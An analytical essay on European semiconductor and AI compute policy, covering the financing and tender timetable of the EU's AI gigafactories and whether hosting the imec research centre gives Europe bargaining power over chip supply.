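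Private partners raise the money to build the EU's AI gigafactories, while public authorities commit to buying computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for construction in advance. The EU would contribute up to €5 billion and member states at least as much, with another €20 billion expected from private investors. Only €1 billion of the EU money is committed so far, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the digital policy think tank Open Future. The other €4 billion, for expansion, depends on the EU budget after 2027.

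The timetable for the AI gigafactories has already slipped twice. Bids were originally due on 12 November, but Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no offers. The absence of offers by then is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because companies seldom submit a bid of this size three weeks early. In November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) kept the 3 December deadline for the three larger sites but moved the one for the four smaller sites to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027, though the February deadline leaves little time for that. It expected the sites to start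 operating within 18 months of signing their contracts.

*Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a joint bid by Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton, with planned sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Nokia would supply the network connecting the sites, so some of the equipment would be European. The tender rules require at least one site to reach full gigafactory size by itself.

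The gigafactories' AI processors will almost certainly be American at first. Consortia may buy from any supplier in Europe or in "likeminded countries", and may set aside part of their purchases for European start-ups, according to *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026), a page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, following the EU–US trade deal. The tender will "privilege and reward" bids that use the latest technology, which favours Nvidia and AMD over a start-up's first product. That is reasonable if the aim is to give European researchers and companies good computers soon, but it makes the gigafactories poor first customers for European chips.

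The tender protects sovereignty mainly through control of the site. The lead partner must be under European control, data from the core operations must stay in the EU, and the law of a member state must apply. But Open Future points out that large foreign cloud companies may become anchor customers, and the services they sell from their share of the site need not meet all the sovereignty conditions. The tender allows this because a gigafactory costs at least €4–5 billion and European customers may not fill it at first. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already often lease new capacity in ordinary data centres, because leasing to them lets developers recover their investment faster. The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, but without European tenants, much of the growth could go to the same three companies.

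The EU can contribute at most 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, so the consortia would have to spend about €29 billion on such infrastructure to draw the full €5 billion. Much of that would go on processors. The €10 billion of public money for computing time is about 19 times the budget of EuroCDP.

The gigafactories would not keep a European leading-edge fab busy, even if they bought only chips made there. Seven sites at the minimum sizes need the equivalent of 600,000 H100s. At a cautious guess of 40 working chips of that size per wafer, the order would take 15,000 wafers, or about two weeks' work for a fab with the capacity of Intel's Irish line. Newer designs do more computing per wafer, so they would need fewer wafers. European chip designers would therefore also have to sell to private cloud companies, and outside Europe, before their orders could justify a fab.

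### How to tell whether the policy works

The Commission's proposed indicators for Chips Act 2.0 would not show whether Europe can supply its own AI compute. One is the value of chips that European data centres and cloud companies use, which would rise even if every gigafactory bought only from Nvidia. The EU's share of world chip design revenue is a better measure, but growth in car chips could raise it even if Europe still relied on American AI processors. The Commission also suggests a target of 100 fabless start-ups with a finished chip design by 2035, ten of them worth over a billion dollars. But a start-up can finish a design without selling any chips, and it can lose a billion-dollar valuation, as Graphcore did.

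Orders for the gigafactories' expansion phase would be much better evidence. By then European designers should have prototypes on the Commission's common test systems, and buyers could compare the prototypes' speed, electricity use and total cost with those of the newest American machines. The evidence would be convincing if a gigafactory chose several thousand European processors on those grounds and a private cloud company then placed a repeat order without being subsidised to choose them. If the prototypes did well in the tests but nobody bought them, money for further design grants would be better spent on software and on contracts with first customers.

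## Whether hosting imec gives Europe bargaining power

Europe will be buying American AI processors made in Taiwan for years, so it needs ways to discourage other governments from cutting off its supply. Several policy papers offer imec as one. They call it a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that others cannot bypass, and Luc Van den hove's talk of reverse dependencies rests on the same idea. Victor De Decker and Marcus Loiseau examine the claim most closely in *Semiconductors and Statecraft*, a 2025 brief for Belgium's Egmont Institute. They accept that imec is a chokepoint but doubt that Belgium controls it.

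Hosting imec gives Europe leverage only if chipmakers elsewhere need its work and cannot replace it soon, and if some European authority can withhold it. Chipmakers do need imec, and a replacement would be slow and expensive to build. Europe's control over access is the weak point. So far imec has shut out only Chinese companies, and it was following American rules when it did.

### How much chipmakers need imec

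The best evidence that chipmakers need imec comes from EUV lithography. "ASML focuses on the machine. We develop the process," Van den hove said in *Understanding imec* (2024), a public discussion at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. imec received one of the first full-field EUV machines in 2006, and TSMC sent a researcher to Leuven that year to work with it, according to *Imec* (2024), a later CSIS report by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell. TSMC began mass production with EUV in 2019.

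Those thirteen years also show how slowly any pressure would work. Van den hove puts the strongest part of imec's research three or four chip generations ahead of manufacturing. If imec locked TSMC out, TSMC's fabs would run as before, and the damage would appear years later as a delay or a more expensive process. Because the threat would take most of a decade to do harm, it would be of little use in a trade dispute. China's export controls on Nexperia, by contrast, held up chips that customers were waiting for.

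Rough figures that Patrick Vandenameele gave Stroh support the same conclusion. He said companies that build whole systems put 95% of their resources into the next product, 4% into the one after that, and less than 1% into disruptive long-term technology. He meant that they need imec to do the long-range work. But a company that spends so little on long-term technology could also manage without imec for quite a while.

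### What it would take to replace imec

Building a rival to imec would take a lot of money and time. imec has put more than $5 billion into its pilot line over 40 years and has persuaded competitors to trust it with their plans. Van den hove says imec is the only place where all the major chipmakers come together for some of their advanced research.

The nearest alternative is the Albany NanoTech Complex in New York State, which in his account works two or three generations ahead of manufacturing, so its work overlaps with imec's. France has CEA-Leti, and Japan has set up a centre of its own. None is a full substitute today, but a government that feared losing access to imec could build on these centres to develop one.

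Partners also keep much of the knowledge they gain at imec. imec owns the intellectual property from a joint programme but licenses it to every company that took part. The engineers whom partners send to Leuven return with practical experience that no licence covers. A company that imec expelled would lose access to future results but would presumably keep most of the past ones.

imec is meanwhile spreading its own expertise. It has centres in Florida and California and does joint research with Purdue University in Indiana. In 2024 Van den hove offered to introduce much of imec's way of working in New York. This makes good sense for an institute with customers everywhere, but it makes Leuven easier to bypass. Shivakumar and colleagues want the United States to work closely with imec in order to regain its lead in chip manufacturing. They treat imec as an asset the West shares, and there is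 no hint that Europe might use it against Washington.

Imec also depends on companies, which provide most of its revenue. If they all left, governments would have to more than triple their contribution to maintain its budget, and replace the tools and staff that partners bring. A mass departure is unlikely, but losing only the large American companies would leave imec with much less worth withholding.

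### Who could withhold it

Imec's managers, rather than any government, run it and set its strategy. The Flemish government reviews their five-year plans. Shivakumar and colleagues list nine seats on the board of directors, none of them for the EU. Four are for academics from Flemish universities, two for Flemish industry, two for economics ministry appointees and one for an education ministry appointee.

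Public authorities can influence imec indirectly. Flanders and the European Commission can attach conditions to their funding, and Belgian authorities can refuse export licences and visas. About a decade ago, Belgian authorities withdrew the residence permit of a Chinese researcher at imec whom they suspected of spying, according to Anda Bologa's commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis, *Europe's Chip Poster Boy Navigates Global Tensions*.

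The larger break with China came from imec's management. Van den hove told the CSIS audience that imec had "drastically reduced" its Chinese work. European export rules were somewhat more tolerant than US ones, he said, but imec fully followed the US rules "on a voluntary basis". His interviewer called this "a great relief".

De Decker and Loiseau write that Belgian policymakers had no say in that decision. They cite the CSIS discussion, but Van den hove did not say there whether he had consulted the government, and Bologa writes of pressure from both Brussels and Washington, so the claim is less certain than the brief makes it sound. Still, imec did apply the stricter American rules when European law did not require it.

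The episode shows that imec can exclude a whole country. But imec's biggest partners come from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and imec sided with them by excluding China. To use imec against the United States, a European government would have to make it turn away Intel or Nvidia.

A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, may further narrow Europe's options by extending American export controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch opposition to the bill at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which China's state news agency, Xinhua, summarises a Politico report. The dispute is mainly about ASML, but it matters for imec because the EU is defending its right to decide its own export controls, and it would need to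 secure that right before it could use those controls to bargain.

Europe would then have to agree on how to use that right, but export controls are still largely a national power, as Schaefer (2026) points out in *Europe's invisible hand in the chip race*. Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* identifies the same weakness in the case for leverage.

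The Centre for Future Generations' *Securing chip access through strategic indispensability* proposes coordinating these decisions at EU level. The think tank names imec among the strengths to protect. It wants countermeasures prepared for when another country restricts Europe's access to chips, with triggers agreed in advance and a fund for companies that suffer. Such a system could work for machines, which have to cross a border, but it would be harder to apply to imec, where the foreign partner's engineers already work on site.

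### Why imec does not want the role

Jo De Boeck, imec's chief strategy officer, told Schaefer, "We don't want to be leveraged, we want to be embraced." Van den hove likes to call imec the Switzerland of semiconductors. Belgium has no large chipmaker that could dominate the research agenda, so rivals can share their early work in Leuven without fearing that it will help a favoured Belgian company.

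imec has turned down European projects to protect this reputation. In 2008 it announced that it would stay out of research under Eureka, a European funding scheme, because such programmes often served as "a form of support for national champions". It later took part to a limited degree. A research centre that once refused European money on those grounds would have trouble explaining to Samsung why its access now depended on a trade dispute with Brussels.

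imec has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and its neutrality has had limits since it began to cut off China. The argument is still sound for American partners. They pay a large part of the bills and have Albany to go to, and Washington could retaliate. Bologa's description of imec as a "powerful weapon" for defending Europe against the Trump administration passes over how quickly it might lose its force once Europe used it.

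A milder version of the idea does not depend on threats. The Centre for Future Generations argues that if the world's chip supply depends on European technology, other countries will have an interest in keeping Europe supplied. Bruegel's *Revamping Europe’s chips strategy* (2026) also recommends that Europe aim to be indispensable rather than self-sufficient. In the text of his speech at NanoIC's opening, premier.be's *Rede*, Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, defined true sovereignty as "being indispensable to everyone". He also called the transatlantic partnership "paramount", which suggests he was not proposing to use imec against the United States.

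Mutual dependence protects Europe best against measures that would damage imec or ASML directly, such as a ban on supplying them with American parts and software. It offers less protection against restrictions on AI processors. The United States could restrict sales of these processors to data centres in Spain or Poland without disrupting the work of Intel's researchers in Leuven. It would lose nothing at imec unless someone in Europe responded by limiting those researchers' access.

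### The Egmont Institute's warning

De Decker and Loiseau call imec by far the most strategic chip research asset on European soil, and Belgium's position "powerful – but fragile". Flanders had meant to build an industry that did both research and manufacturing, and in 1984 it set up imec for research and a company called MIETEC to make chips. imec prospered, while MIETEC became BelGaN after a series of mergers and takeovers and went bankrupt in 2024.

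The main worry in the brief is which companies pay for imec's research. As European customers in cars and consumer electronics stagnated, imec came to rely more on partners outside the EU, whose interests influence what it studies. The brief gives no figure for the foreign share. Its list of partners includes some European companies, such as ASML, but most of the big names are American or Asian.

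According to the brief, the 2023 Chips Act reinforced the pattern. Because of NanoIC, Belgium benefits more than any other country from the research pillar, but it plays no part in the pillar that supports factories. Germany got approval for €5 billion in aid to TSMC's Dresden venture. The brief also lists €7.5 billion for STMicroelectronics and GlobalFoundries in France, though that appears to be the whole project's cost rather than the subsidy. The Act left most of the spending to national budgets, which favoured countries that could afford large subsidies, whereas Belgium's public debt is over 105% of its GDP. If the Commission's proposed leading-edge fab went to Dresden, the imbalance would grow.

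Funding imec's research is a good deal for Flanders, even if it gives Belgium no power over other countries. Shivakumar and colleagues cite an independent 2020 analysis which found that each euro of Flemish support for imec added €7 to the Belgian economy and brought back €3.70 in taxes.

The brief also criticizes the small size of imec's spin-offs, saying that none of the more than 100 had reached a value of $1 billion or grown beyond 500 employees. The 2024 CSIS report mentions two billion-dollar companies among the 23 that imec's investment fund had backed, but the fund also invests in companies that did not begin at imec. It is unclear whether any imec spin-off has reached $1 billion since. "We make good money, but peanuts compared to what we could make," said Olivier Rousseaux, who runs venture development at imec, describing innovations that bring in billions for others while imec collects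 project fees.

De Decker and Loiseau recommend that Belgium:

- take the lead among member states in shaping Chips Act 2.0, with more EU money and less reliance on national aid
- press for a common EU position on chip export controls
- draft a roadmap, like Japan's, for gradually reviving advanced chip manufacturing in Belgium and Europe
- open up pension funds and other private capital to chip companies
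- link chip policy more closely to health, energy and carmaking
- ease immigration for chip specialists and train more at home
- raise research spending from 3.32% to 4% of GDP.

The export-control proposal most directly addresses the lack of control over imec. Belgium could pursue it through the Semicon Coalition, a group of nine EU countries formed in March 2025. The brief calls the coalition Belgium's best way to influence European chip policy besides imec.

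The manufacturing roadmap is less convincing. The same authors warn that the Chips Act's emphasis on 2 nm may not suit European industry, and that Belgium cannot match German or French subsidies. The encouraging sign they cite is a European investor's commitment of €250 million, about 1% of the lowest estimate for the Commission's fab, to restart the BelGaN plant. *Belgium's last chip fab was bought, mirrored, then closed* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that prosecutors had held a BelGaN researcher since May over secrets allegedly sent to a Chinese "mirror company".

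### Whose industry uses the research

Japan has drawn on imec in its attempt to return to advanced chipmaking. Its 2 nm venture, Rapidus, became a core imec partner in 2023 and gained access to imec's pilot line and technology. De Decker and Loiseau conclude that imec could also be the foundation for advanced manufacturing in Europe, if governments had a clear strategy. But imec was only one of several sources of help for Rapidus, which also works with the American company IBM in Albany on its 2 nm process. Japan's government announced $3.9 billion in support for Rapidus in April 2024 alone.

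American cloud companies are the next partners imec wants. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google control about half of the world's data-centre capacity and increasingly design their own chips. "They are screaming for solutions," Vandenameele told Vifflin of Reuters, and power use is their main problem. He told Stroh that such partners would be crucial to keeping imec relevant. The Commission wants Europe to depend less on these companies, but imec's research may well make their data centres cheaper to run.

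Celestial AI, an American start-up, shows how imec's work can end up with a foreign company even when imec does its job well. The company uses light to move data between processors and memory, which takes less time and energy than electrical wiring. Vandenameele said in December 2025 that the company's distinguishing component came out of an imec programme. imec helped build a prototype, guided the company through fundraising and was preparing to transfer the technology to foundries. *Deep tech venture support advanced optical interconnect technology*, an imec case study, makes the weaker claim that imec's work informed the technology "in part".

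Marvell, an American chip company, completed its purchase of Celestial AI on 2 February 2026 (Marvell, 2026). The price was $3.25 billion in cash and stock, according to *Marvell Looks to Acquire Celestial AI* in Optics and Photonics News. A week later in Leuven, De Wever expressed regret that European ideas too often go into production elsewhere.

The sale matters more because the Centre for Future Generations identifies optical links for data centres as a field where Europe could still create a new chokepoint. imec had the research and an early relationship with a promising company. If it held shares, it presumably profited from the sale. Marvell now owns the product, and any European influence over it depends on the rights imec kept in its licences.

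### Control over NanoIC and its results

NanoIC gives the EU a chance to set firmer terms, since public money pays for more than half of it. The funding contracts should show whether the Commission or Flanders can refuse a user, or whether imec's management decides alone. A clause letting the Commission suspend access for companies from a country that had cut off Europe's chip supply would give Europe bargaining power, at least in theory.

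Chip companies are already resisting milder conditions in the next EU budget. In November ESIA opposed rigid limits on intellectual property, research results and technology transfers within a corporate group. It wants the EU to judge the risks by how much research, design and manufacturing a company does in Europe. This test would keep global partners in European programmes, but a company could pass it with a large laboratory in Leuven while making all its leading-edge chips in Asia.

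The first factory to use a NanoIC process will be better evidence of Europe's bargaining power than the contracts, though it may not be known until the 2030s. TSMC could take the process to Taiwan under an ordinary licence, as imec's partners have long done. Intel could use it in Ireland, which would bring jobs and some security of supply, but Intel would still make the decisions in California. Europe's position would be much stronger if a European equipment maker or chip designer had an exclusive part in the process, because a foreign foundry would then need that company's continued cooperation as well as imec's past research.
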